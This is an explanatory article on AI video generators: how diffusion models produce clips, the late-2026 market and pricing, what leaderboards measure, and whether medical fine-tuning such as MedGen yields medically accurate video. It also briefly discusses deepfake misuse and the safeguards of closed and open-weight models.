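# Generated Video in Health Education, Animation and Advertising: Uses, Accuracy and Misuse

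## How does a video generator turn a prompt into a clip?

A video generator is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces new video from a written description, a still image, a sound recording or another video. People use them to make advertisements, cartoons and film effects, and hospitals and researchers have begun to try them for explaining illnesses and operations to patients. They can also show a real doctor giving advice the doctor never gave, or a doctor who does not exist. One recent video generator is Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released in China in February 2026. According to the company's report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the model accepts text, pictures, audio and video together and returns a clip of 4 to 15 seconds, with sound and picture generated jointly.

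Diffusion transformers and a training method called flow matching dominate current video generation, according to *PVBench*, a test of physical realism (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Diffusion means starting from random noise and gradually removing it until a picture remains. A transformer is the kind of neural network also used in chatbots. Companies that sell access to their models publish little about how they work, so the details below come mostly from Tencent's HunyuanVideo and Alibaba's Wan, whose makers did publish them.

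### Compressing the video

Even a short video contains a lot of data. *MedGen* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical video generator, built on HunyuanVideo, that works with clips of 93 frames, each 720 pixels wide and 480 high. At 24 frames a second, such a clip lasts just under four seconds. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the clip holds about 96 million numbers.

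A generator therefore works on a compressed version of the clip, called the latent, which gives latent diffusion its name. Developers first train two networks together, an encoder that compresses a clip and a decoder that rebuilds it, by penalising differences between the original and the copy. The encoder in *HunyuanVideo* (2024) shrinks a video 4 times in time and 8 times in each of height and width. It handles the first frame separately, so 93 frames become 1 + 92/4 = 24. The height falls from 480 to 60 and the width from 720 to 90. The encoder stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, or about 2.1 million in total, compared with 96 million in the original. Some detail is lost, and Tencent's team compares its encoder with others on lettering, small faces and complex textures, where such losses are easy to see.

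The transformer reads this latent as a sequence of small blocks, or tokens. In *Wan* (2025) each token covers a patch of 2 by 2 positions within one compressed frame. With patches of that size the example clip becomes

$$24 \times 30 \times 45 = 32{,}400 \text{ tokens.}$$

The number of tokens matters because a transformer uses an operation called attention to relate every token to every other. *LTX-Video* (2025) notes that the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 32,400 tokens, there are roughly a billion pairs each time attention runs. If every pixel were a token, there would be about a million times as many. This growth also helps explain why generated clips tend to last seconds rather than minutes, since doubling a clip's length roughly quadruples the computation for attention.

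Compression factors differ between models. The encoder in the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) compresses video by a factor of 16 in each spatial direction, while LTX-Video's encoder compresses it by 32 in each spatial direction and by 8 in time.

### Learning to remove noise

To train the transformer, developers take a real clip with a caption, encode it, and mix it with random noise. The transformer receives the mixture and must predict the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. In symbols, training minimises

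$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,x_1,\,c,\,t}\,\big\|\,u(x_t, c, t;\theta) - (x_1 - x_0)\,\big\|^2, \qquad x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0 .$$

Here $x_1$ is the compressed real clip and $x_0$ is noise of the same size. The number $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip), and $x_t$ is a mixture of the two in which $t$ is the clip's share. The caption, turned into numbers by a language model, is $c$. The letter $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, of which HunyuanVideo has 13 billion. The transformer's prediction is $u$, and the correct answer is $x_1 - x_0$. The double bars and the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the two, taken number by number. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average of that sum over many clips, captions, draws of noise and values of $t$. The result is the loss, $\mathcal{L}$, which training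 reduces.

Suppose one of the two million numbers has a clean value of 0.8, its noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25. The transformer receives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1 and should predict 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If it predicts 1.0, this number adds (1.2 − 1.0)² = 0.04 to the loss.

The reports on Wan and HunyuanVideo give the same objective, and *Hierarchical Diffusion for Camera-controlled Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026), a paper from October, still uses it.

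Captions are the model's only link between language and pictures, and software writes most of them. Tencent's team trained a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, to describe each clip's content, background, style, shot type, lighting and atmosphere. If that captioning model mislabels an instrument, the generator learns the wrong name for it.

### From the prompt to the finished clip

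After training, the model can generate a clip from a user's prompt. In HunyuanVideo, a language model first rewrites the prompt to resemble the training captions, and a text encoder turns the result into numbers. The program then fills a latent of the right size with pure noise. The transformer predicts the direction towards a clip that would fit the text, the program moves the latent a small step that way, and the cycle repeats. Fifty steps is common, though developers have distilled some models so that they need only three. Finally, the decoder turns the latent into frames.

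The prompt influences every step. In Wan, the video tokens draw on the prompt through cross-attention, a form of attention that runs from one sequence to another. HunyuanVideo instead joins text and video tokens into a single sequence in its later layers. Many systems also use classifier-free guidance. They run the transformer once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions so that the clip follows the prompt more closely.

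### Why the result looks right without having to be right

The formula measures only the distance between a prediction and a clip in the training set. It has no term for whether a needle enters the correct muscle or a dropped glass falls at the right speed.

Training a model to match footage does not ensure that its clips obey the laws of physics. A perfect match to real footage would, but the match is far from perfect, and some of the footage is not real. Tencent's raw pool included animation, and the filters described in its report screen for things like sharpness, attractive composition, movement and stray text, but not for whether the events shown are correct. When a user asks for a new clip, there is also no true version to compare it with.

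The squared error also penalises mistakes in colour and texture far more than slightly wrong movement, because they change far more of the numbers being compared. *VideoJAM* (Chefer, Singer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Meta on a model with 4 billion weights, by shuffling the frames of 35,000 training videos and comparing the loss before and after. The loss barely changed up to step 60 of the 100 denoising steps. This is partly expected, because the early steps contain mostly noise. But a second experiment indicated that those steps also fix the clip's coarse motion, so the training signal was weakest at the steps that mattered for movement. Training the model to predict motion as well as appearance made the loss very sensitive to shuffling. *MoGAN* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which one model produced two clips and the one with the lower loss (0.36 against 0.39) had worse ghosting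 and jitter.

Developers adjust their models after the main training and could in principle add the missing checks then, but they have mostly adjusted for looks. Tencent's team picked about a million clips for the last stage, and its annotators judged colour harmony, lighting, layout and the quality of the motion. ByteDance asked evaluators to tell Seedance 2.0's output from real video and used the results in its aesthetic tuning, which rewards convincing output. Other teams use a second model to score the output, but according to *MoGAN* these scoring models process only a few frames and capture meaning and beauty better than physical dynamics. Narrow checks are possible. In *PISA Experiments* (2025), researchers rewarded a generator for matching the simulated path and shape of a falling object, and its motion improved. A computer can calculate how an object should fall, but it is much harder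 to specify a correct answer for a wound dressing or a resuscitation.

The gap showed in a 2026 test in which Chen and colleagues had six models generate clips from 600 prompts, measured how the objects moved, and scored the results out of 100. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 did best overall. Working from text alone, it scored 92.2 for following the prompt but 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws, where no other model scored above 26. The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30% of the clips obeyed physics. However, the ranking of the scores agreed fairly well with human raters, with a correlation of 0.77.

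Picture quality is a poor guide to how accurately a model moves objects. *RigidBench* (2026) compared clips from eight generators with reference videos of moving solid objects. Wan's frames were the most similar to the reference overall, while the two Seedance 2.0 variants had the least similar frames but the most accurate object paths.

Physical accuracy is especially important in surgical video because the events that matter in an operation are physical. In their review, *Surgical Video Generation From Diffusion to World Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that current diffusion models do not explicitly represent how tissue deforms, how force travels or how fluids flow. These models reproduce how operations usually look.

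### Four different things called "AI video"

The process described so far is full synthesis, in which the model produces every pixel. Health studies use "AI video" much more loosely. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated videos in medical science popularization and education*, reviewed ten studies under one heading, which covered tools that work and fail in different ways. The tools included OpenAI's generator Sora, the avatar service HeyGen, and the video makers InVideo, Pictory and Lumen5.

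An avatar is a synthetic presenter. The software animates a face and lips to match a script or a recording, often in a voice cloned from a sample of a real person's speech. The medical content comes from the script, so the risks lie in what the script says and whose face and voice the system copies. In *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, a project on surgery for misaligned eyes, the team uploaded training videos to a service called Tavus to create the avatar. An AI tool drafted the script, people checked and edited it, and the team joined the clips.

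Tools such as InVideo, Pictory and Lumen5 have mostly assembled videos from stock footage. A language model writes a narration, a synthetic voice reads it, and the software matches each sentence with a clip from a library. The clips may be genuine but have little to do with the narration, because a general library can easily lack footage of the operation the narrator is describing.

The last kind uses no video model. In *Manimator* (2025), a language model writes a Python program for Manim, an animation library, and running the program produces the video. *Code2Video* (2025) contrasts this approach with "pixel-based" diffusion. Shapes and labels appear exactly where the code puts them, and a person who finds an error can correct the line that caused it. The explanation can still be wrong. A newer system, *EcoVid* (2026), ties each sentence of the narration to a state of the picture and automatically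 checks the layout.

The labels on published studies do not always distinguish these tools. *AI-Generated Avatar Videos for Postoperative Patient Education Among Health Care Workers* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) tested avatars, but its keywords include "text to video", the usual name for full synthesis. The distinction matters because good results from an avatar reading a checked script are no evidence that a generator can draw a knee joint. Stock-footage tools also differ enough from Sora that their bad results are only weak evidence about it.

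### Fine-tuning and open weights

Training a generator from scratch takes enormous amounts of video and computing, so people who want one for a specialized field usually fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common alternative that needs less computing, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

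LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full training does. A transformer stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. HunyuanVideo works with vectors of 3,072 numbers, so a square matrix of that width has about 9.4 million entries. LoRA represents the changes to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one of 3,072 by $r$ and the other of $r$ by 3,072, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 32, which Wang and colleagues chose for MedGen, the two together have about 197,000 entries, or 2% of the full matrix. Their LoRA training took half the graphics-processor time of full training for the same number of steps. The resulting file is also small enough to share easily, and anyone with the base model can add it.

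Neither method normally changes the objective. Fine-tuning on operations gives the model better examples of what operations look like, but training still uses the same squared error to measure how well the model imitates them.

All of this requires access to the weights. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters within the terms of a licence. HunyuanVideo and Wan have open weights. Their makers call them open-source, but having open weights does not mean that the training videos are public. A closed model such as Seedance 2.0 stays on its owner's servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid connection.

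A hospital can run a generator with open weights on its own machines, which Ma and colleagues recommend where privacy matters. But the owner of a closed service can refuse a prompt, suspend an account or watermark every clip, whereas someone running a downloaded model can remove such safeguards or fine-tune the model on footage of a particular doctor.

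## Who can make realistic video now, and at what cost?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it ten months later, as Sora Turbo, to a mixed reception. By then Sora had many competitors, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*.

The second version attracted far more attention. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced it on 30 September 2025, along with an app for making clips. The model could generate synchronised speech and sound effects. Developers could also use it through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection between their own software and the model. OpenAI's *Videos*, the API's reference page, lists clips of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. The app went viral, and critics soon complained of realistic deepfakes. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted videos of public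 figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers only after family estates and an actors' union protested. A family doctor depicted in such videos would have much less leverage over the company.

In an agreement with OpenAI that December, Disney planned to take a $1 billion stake in the company and license 200 characters to Sora, according to The Week's *OpenAI*. The first clips were due in early 2026, with a selection on Disney+. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the two companies wound down the partnership. Reuters reported that Sora's heavy use of computing power had become a burden on other teams, and WIRED reported that OpenAI was narrowing its focus before going public, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Drops Sora Short-Form AI Video Platform* (2026).

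OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April and scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Anyone who had built a product on Sora had six months from the first announcement to find a replacement.

Sora may come back, though not as a video service run by OpenAI. In October The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* prompted a round of stories about its return. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that would adapt Sora for film-makers and give OpenAI shares in return. The founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and the investor Sujay Jaswa. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, and neither had commented publicly. In early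 November 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) reported that OpenAI seemed about to restart Sora, but it was describing the same proposed deal.

### The models of late 2026

People still had plenty of video generators after Sora closed. Some of the demand moved to Chinese services, according to 杨 in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, a report on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. One of them, the video company Kuaishou's Kling, had more than 100 million users and nearly 50,000 business customers by June 2026, 深眸财经 reported. In May, Google had added its own generator, Gemini Omni Flash, to YouTube Shorts for free, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). People can now make a realistic clip with little more than a phone, though the newest models offer much more control.

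| Closed model | Released | Longest single clip | With extensions | Reference material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 31 July 2026 | 30 seconds | several minutes | 30 images, 10 videos and 10 sound clips |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | 15 October 2026 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 15 items in all, including up to 10 images and 5 videos |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 5 November 2026 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 6 images |

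All three models produce sound as well as pictures. The details of Seedance come from ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), and most of the details of Kling come from 杨. Nangia (2026) announced the 15-second clips and a 30% price cut for Google's model in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* lists the model's other limits from Google's documentation.

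Reference material lets a user show the model a particular face, object or movement instead of describing it. A hospital could use it to keep the same nurse and the same inhaler in every shot. Someone who has collected photographs and recordings of a real doctor could also use it to impersonate that doctor. Kling 4.0 also matches lip movements to speech in several languages, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026), so one presenter can address patients who speak different languages. *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (温, 2026) reports that businesses and developers began to get API access on 21 October.

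According to the same gen-ai.news item, Kling 4.0 is competitive with Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0, but not clearly better. Alibaba has connected Wan 3.0 to software for office work and lesson preparation, which makes it the most obviously educational product of the group.

In mid-November DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* gave the same prompts to four Chinese models, Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Wan 3.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview. Seedance did best on facial expressions and fight scenes. Kling did best on a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls in which a blow at one end sends out the ball at the other. In Wan's version the balls flew about. But Wan followed a set of reference pictures most faithfully, while Kling changed the number on an electronic scale and Seedance turned a U-shaped magnet into a round one. One reviewer's verdict on a handful of clips is too little evidence to rank the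 models, but the errors matter because a model that changes the reading on a scale could also change the dose marked on a syringe.

General-purpose AI agents can now do much of the remaining work. 深眸财经 describes how Nate Herk, who makes online videos, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about the model's release. The agent researched and scripted the video, used other tools to create a synthetic presenter and a narration in a cloned voice, and edited the result with music. Agents can also write animation as code.

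### What the leaderboards measure

Makers choose the clips they show in their announcements, so blind votes are a useful check. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a website where visitors see two videos made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* turns these votes into an Elo score for each model. On the standard Elo scale, which comes from chess, the expected share of votes for model A over model B depends only on the difference between their scores, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

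$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* ranks only open-weight models. The top four on 25 November 2026 were as follows.

| Open-weight model | Released | Elo score (95% interval) | Price per minute from its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | July 2026 | 1159 (1146–1172) | $4.80 |
| Pika H3 Flex | October 2026 | 1124 (1110–1138) | $2.10 |
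| LTX-2.5 Fast | August 2026 | 939 (925–953) | $7.80 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | August 2026 | 938 (924–952) | $10.20 |

MiniMax H3 leads LTX-2.5 Fast by 220 points, so voters would be expected to prefer its clip about 78% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−220/400))). At the nearest and farthest ends of the two models' intervals, that share would be 75% or 81%. The 35-point gap between MiniMax H3 and Pika H3 Flex gives the higher-scoring model only 55% of votes, a difference few users would notice from a couple of clips. Price is a poor guide to these preferences, since LTX-2.5 Pro costs almost five times as much as Pika H3 Flex and scores 186 points lower.

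Scores from different leaderboards can't be compared. Seedance 2.0 had 1,211 points at Artificial Analysis in June 2026, but *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives it 1,460 on a rival site, Arena. Changes to a leaderboard can also affect scores. LTX-2.3 Fast, an older model, had 976 points in June and 836 in November, after Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its leaderboard, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has got worse.

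Votes within a single leaderboard can be used to compare open-weight models with closed ones. In June, the best open-weight model for making video with sound from text was 235 points behind the leader, so voters would have preferred the leader about 79% of the time. By 24 August, the open-weight MiniMax H3 had caught up with two of the best closed models at animating still pictures. It had 1,184 points on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, against 1,191 for Seedance 2.0 and 1,182 for Gemini Omni Flash. The comparison with June is rough because the two boards cover different tasks. Google has since released Omni 1.2 Flash, which topped two Arena boards in November, according to DoNews, so closed models may have pulled ahead again.

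None of these votes measure accuracy. Voters have no textbook or real footage to compare the clips with, and someone who does not know which way a heart valve opens will pick the clip that looks better. The votes also average over many kinds of prompts, so a model could do well overall and badly on anatomy. Each vote compares two finished clips, so it doesn't show how many attempts a user needs to get a usable shot, or whether a character looks the same across a series of clips.

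### What a three-minute video costs

At $4.80 a minute, a hospital using MiniMax H3 to make a three-minute video on preparing for an operation would spend $14.40 on generation if every clip were usable at the first attempt. Five takes of each shot would bring the cost to $72, which is also the average cost if one take in five is good enough.

Google charges about $0.07 a second for Omni 1.2 Flash at 720p, according to TrustList, so three minutes of video cost about $12.50 for one take and $63 for five. The price triples at 4K. Three minutes would cost $6.30 for one take or $31.50 for five with Pika H3 Flex, and $30.60 or $153 with LTX-2.5 Pro. Some Chinese services are cheaper still. Vidu Q4 Preview starts at 0.09 yuan a second, or a little over $2 for three minutes.

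These sums leave out the cost of expert review. Someone with medical knowledge has to check the script, then check the clips for a wrong instrument, a wrong movement or a changed label, and check again after each correction. If a clinician's time costs, say, $100 an hour, three hours of checking add $300, about four times the cost of generating all five takes. Editing, translation and testing the video with patients cost extra, so cheaper generation barely changes the budget for a carefully made health video.

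The price of generating video matters much more to people who skip the checking. At the same $4.80 a minute, a 30-second advertisement for a fake remedy costs $2.40, and a hundred versions with different presenters cost $240.

Prices have moved in both directions. In March, the day after OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, ByteDance's consumer service Jimeng withdrew a discount, raising the price of a 15-second video from 45 credits to 120, as 深眸财经 reported. For business customers, however, ByteDance introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini at about 0.5 yuan a second, roughly $4 a minute. Kling lost more than 2 billion yuan between the start of 2025 and March 2026 and does not expect to break even in any quarter before the end of 2028, so its investors are in effect paying for part of every clip. A hospital planning a library of videos cannot count on today's prices lasting, and the service it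 uses may be discontinued, as with Sora.

### Who can refuse a request?

An open-weight model removes the second of those worries, because a hospital that has downloaded MiniMax H3 can keep using it even if MiniMax closes the service. The hospital can also fine-tune the model, just as the medical generator MedGen was fine-tuned from HunyuanVideo, and can use a patient's photographs or scans as references without sending them to another company. It needs its own graphics processors and people to run them. The privacy benefit disappears if the hospital uses the model through MiniMax's API, which is the kind of access priced in the table above.

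The drawback is that the maker gives up the control that the owner of a closed service keeps. Google, for example, built checks into Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026. The Next Web reported that users have to record themselves saying a series of numbers to create an avatar. This makes it harder to build one from a video of someone else, because a lecture found online will not contain those numbers in the right order. Google also held back general speech editing while it tested how to offer it responsibly, and it puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in every video from the model.

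These checks have limits. The recording requirement applies to the avatar feature, and someone who fails it can try a different service. Companies also decide how strict to be. OpenAI tightened its rules on public figures after the Sora app had launched and drawn complaints. Still, a company that runs its own model can tighten its rules for everyone at once. When OpenAI closed Sora, every user lost access, including those making deepfakes.

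With a downloadable model such as LTX-2.5, the maker has to rely mainly on the licence to limit misuse. A licence can forbid impersonation or medical fraud, and a breach can give the maker grounds to sue. But the maker first has to discover the breach and identify who committed it, without being able to monitor how downloaded copies are used. Hospitals and advertising agencies are likely to comply because they have lawyers and reputations to protect, but an anonymous seller of miracle cures has little reason even to read the terms. The maker also can't correct a mistake after release, because withdrawing the official download does not delete the copies people already have.

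## Does training on medical video make a generator medically accurate?

Open weights also let researchers continue training a model on medical footage, in the hope that it will learn some medicine. Sun, You and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Bora*, fine-tuning a general model, Open-Sora, on endoscopy, ultrasound, real-time magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and microscope footage of cells. Bora's clips lasted five seconds and measured 256 by 256 pixels, and quality dropped noticeably when the team tried to generate 16-second clips.

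Sun and colleagues used software to judge the results and reported no ratings by doctors. Video-LLaMA, a program that describes videos, assessed whether each clip came from the real world. Bora scored 0.66 out of 1, about twice the score of the best general model. This is a weak test because, as they write, language models describe medical material much less well than everyday scenes. They add that the captions often repeat one another, which leads to mix-ups between the four kinds of footage. In one example, descriptions meant for cells and MRI produced endoscopy and ultrasound footage.

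MedGen, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2025, covers far more of medicine, including clinical practice, teaching, imaging, animation and popular science. They report that it leads open models in both visual quality and medical accuracy and rivals commercial systems. There is some evidence for the claim about visual quality but very little for the one about medical accuracy.

### From 25 million YouTube videos to 55,803 clips

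The training collection, MedVideoCap-55K, began with the titles and descriptions of 25 million YouTube videos. The team used a list of medical keywords and a text classifier to identify 37,000 of them as medical. They then added more videos from the same channels, bringing the total to 140,000 videos and 10,269 hours. Roughly three-quarters of the videos were therefore included because of the channel that posted them.

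Next, software classified one frame per second as medical or non-medical. It kept stretches of at least about six seconds in which all the sampled frames were classified as medical and neighbouring frames looked alike. After the team dropped low-resolution clips, 111,000 remained. Further filters removed clips with black borders, more than 20 words of on-screen text across five sampled frames, or poor scores for looks or technical quality. That left 55,803 clips, averaging eight seconds.

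These steps all select for video that is about medicine and looks good, but none of them checks whether the medicine is right. A well-lit demonstration of an outdated way to dress a burn would pass every filter, while a hospital's careful video would be rejected for having large subtitles. People inspected 200 random clips at each stage, but they were looking for clutter and similar visual faults.

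OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the captions, which average 174 words. For each clip it received eight frames, the video's title and description, and a transcript. For an eight-second clip, that is one frame per second, so a quick movement such as a needle entering the skin can fall between frames. GPT-4o then has to infer the movement or leave it out. The team supplied the title and transcript to reduce invented detail, which probably helps when a teaching hospital posted the video. But if the uploader is wrong about what is happening, the caption is likely to repeat the mistake. According to the ethics statement, people checked the captions and removed inappropriate or identifying material. It does not mention checking for medical errors.

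Limited evidence suggests that expert help would improve the captions. In *MedGRPO* (2025), a project on software that interprets medical video, twelve participants preferred machine-written captions produced with the help of expert annotations over those produced from the raw frames 82% of the time. Their preference does not establish that the captions were accurate.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned HunyuanVideo with LoRA for 50,000 steps of 32 clips each, or more than 28 passes through the whole collection.

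### What a score of 70.93 measures

The team compared MedGen with 19 other models by writing 200 medical prompts and generating one clip per prompt with each model at its default settings. The commercial models were the latest versions available before 10 February 2025, so "Sora" means the first Sora. The team called its test Med-VBench, after VBench, a widely used test of general video quality.

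Med-VBench has five measures. Imaging quality includes sharpness and noise. Subject consistency and background consistency measure whether people, objects and surroundings keep the same appearance from frame to frame, and motion smoothness penalises jerky movement. Warping error is based on three people's ratings of how distorted each clip looked, and is the only measure on which a lower number is better.

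| Model | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Background consistency | Motion smoothness | Warping error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo (MedGen's base) | 65.85 | 91.47 | 95.82 | 99.20 | 45.00 | 67.89 |
| MedGen | 72.50 | 94.41 | 97.39 | 99.76 | 38.50 | 70.93 |
| Sora | 71.96 | 93.40 | 95.36 | 99.21 | 28.40 | 71.92 |
| Kling 1.6 | 74.42 | 95.64 | 93.19 | 97.39 | 26.70 | 72.32 |

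The total follows from the other five columns. If $I$, $S$, $B$ and $M$ are the first four scores and $W$ is the warping error, then

$$\text{Total} = \frac{I + S + B + M + (100 - W)}{6}.$$

For MedGen this gives (72.50 + 94.41 + 97.39 + 99.76 + 61.50)/6 = 70.93, as printed, and the formula also reproduces the other three totals. Dividing the sum of five scores by six means a flawless model would get 83.3 rather than 100, but it does not affect the ranking. The team may have kept the six from before it dropped VBench's aesthetic score as less relevant to medicine.

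More importantly, none of the five measures assesses medical correctness, so a sharp, steady clip of a nurse injecting insulin into the wrong part of the body could score close to the maximum.

MedGen beats its base model by about three points. Sharper images account for 1.11 of those points and lower distortion for 1.08. The warping error appears to be the percentage of clips that at least two of the three raters found moderately or severely distorted. If so, 77 of MedGen's 200 clips failed, compared with 90 of HunyuanVideo's. If the clips were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in five comparisons. The values for Sora and Kling can't be percentages of 200 clips, because those would have to end in .0 or .5. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but they may have rated a different number of clips for those two models.

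Still, the training collection seems to improve the picture. A second base model, Mochi, rose from 59.84 to 62.77 after training on it, with sharper images and less distortion. HunyuanVideo was also trained on just 10,000 teaching videos and tested on other types of medical video. Its score rose by 2 to 3 points for clinical practice, popular science and imaging, but fell by 3 points for animation, which is a drawback for anyone who wants an animated explanation for patients.

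An appendix to the MedGen paper contains the nearest thing to an automatic fact check. It uses VideoScore, a model trained to predict human ratings. For "factual consistency", MedGen scored 3.22, compared with 2.91 for its base model, HunyuanVideo, 3.82 for Sora and 3.86 for Kling. MedGen's gain over its base is only tentative evidence of better accuracy, because Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) later found in *Sci-VBench* that VideoScore's average score had a correlation of just 0.41 with experts' ratings of scientific correctness in generated science videos. Ratings by people without expertise or a scoring guide had a correlation of 0.68 with the experts' ratings.

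### What the three doctors compared

The claim of medical accuracy therefore rests on the judgments of three doctors. They saw pairs of anonymous clips made from the same prompt, one by MedGen and one by a randomly chosen competitor. They picked the better clip separately for text alignment, medical accuracy and visual quality, or chose "Both Loss" if neither was satisfactory. The doctors agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.83, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues give the win rates only in a chart, and call MedGen's performance on medical accuracy "outstanding".

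This design works well for comparing which of two models doctors prefer, but it can't show how often MedGen is right, because a clip with two errors beats a clip with five. The share of "Both Loss" verdicts on medical accuracy would come closest to an error rate. Doctors may also find it hard to judge each criterion separately. If one clip shows a hand with six fingers, the other is likely to win on accuracy even if both show the wrong technique.

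The prompts also limit what doctors can check. The only example printed in the paper describes a team in scrubs, masks and caps around a draped patient, in an atmosphere of "precision and care". It doesn't name an operation, a particular instrument or a step. A doctor can see whether everyone is wearing a mask, but has no correct procedure to compare the clip with. If many of the 200 prompts are like this, "medical accuracy" mostly measures whether the scene looks like a hospital.

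### A gain of one clip

Wang and colleagues also used generated clips for data augmentation, adding them to the training material for a classifier, a program that sorts medical videos into categories. If MedGen's clips resemble real medicine, training on them should make the classifier better at sorting real videos. They report that MedGen's clips raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to 15.3 points on the endoscopy collection HyperKvasir and 11.7 on SurgVisDom, well above the gains from HunyuanVideo's clips.

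The paper does not give the sizes of its test sets, but the reported accuracies suggest what they probably were. On HyperKvasir, the accuracies are 44.44% and 55.56%, or 4/9 and 5/9. On SurgVisDom, they are 14.29%, 28.57% and 42.86%, or 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. On a third collection, MedVidCL, they are 61.73%, 63.58% and 64.81%, which fit 100, 103 and 105 correct answers out of 162. Multiples of these sizes would also fit, but accuracies that differ only by ninths on HyperKvasir and sevenths on SurgVisDom strongly suggest test sets of nine and seven clips.

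If so, MedGen's gain on HyperKvasir is one more clip sorted correctly. The SurgVisDom result is stranger. Suppose that the seven clips belong to three categories, with three clips in the largest and two in each of the others. Suppose also that the classifier has learned nothing and always names the largest category. Its scores would be as follows:

- Accuracy is 3/7, or 42.86%.
- Recall, the share of a category's clips that the classifier finds, is 100% for the largest category and 0 for the others. The average is 33.33%.
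- Precision, the share of the classifier's answers that are right, is 42.86% for the largest category and counts as 0 for the others. The average is 14.29%.
- F1 is 60% for the largest category and 0 for the others, which averages to 20.00%.

The paper reports exactly these four figures for MedGen. HunyuanVideo's figures match those of a classifier that always names one of the smaller categories. MedGen's apparent advantage on SurgVisDom may therefore come only from a classifier that always gives the same answer, one that happens to be correct more often.

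Only MedVidCL seems to have had a reasonably large test set. On it, adding MedGen's clips led to five more correct answers out of 162 than adding no clips, and two more than adding HunyuanVideo's. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the augmentation test does not show that MedGen's videos are medically accurate.

### Tests that check the procedure

More than a year after MedGen, *REMEDY* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the kind of test MedGen needed. The researchers took 900 opening frames from real medical videos, 290 of them from MedVideoCap-55K, and asked five open-weight models to continue each one with a correctly performed procedure. GPT-4o marked every clip against a checklist for its task. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), for instance, the rescuer's hands must be on the chest and the chest must visibly sink. A clip succeeds only if it passes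 every essential item and has no critical failure.

MiniMax H3, which also leads the open-weight models in blind votes, did best and succeeded in 28.25% of its clips. Success depended heavily on the task:

| Task | MiniMax H3's success rate |
|---|---|
| Physical examination | 74% |
| Wound care | 68% |
| Dental procedures | 62.5% |
| Access to a vein | 50% |
| Injection | 16% |
| Suturing | 7% |
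| CPR | 5% |

The 5% for CPR is one clip out of 20. The top tasks may have scored higher partly because their checklists are easier to satisfy. One question about physical examination is whether the clinician makes deliberate movements rather than just resting a hand on the patient. In suturing, the needle has to engage the tissue. The failures the team illustrates include hands that leave the chest during CPR and fingers that merge during an injection.

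Visual scores were a poor guide to these results. H3 had the lowest score of the five models for technical continuity, which penalises frozen, repeated and black frames. LTX-2.5 had the highest, 98.7 out of 100, but succeeded in only about 13% of its clips. On measures like those in Med-VBench, the much older LTX-Video kept people and backgrounds steadier than LTX-2.5 did, but it succeeded in only about 4% of its clips. This is direct evidence that a total such as MedGen's 70.93 can't be used as a measure of medical accuracy.

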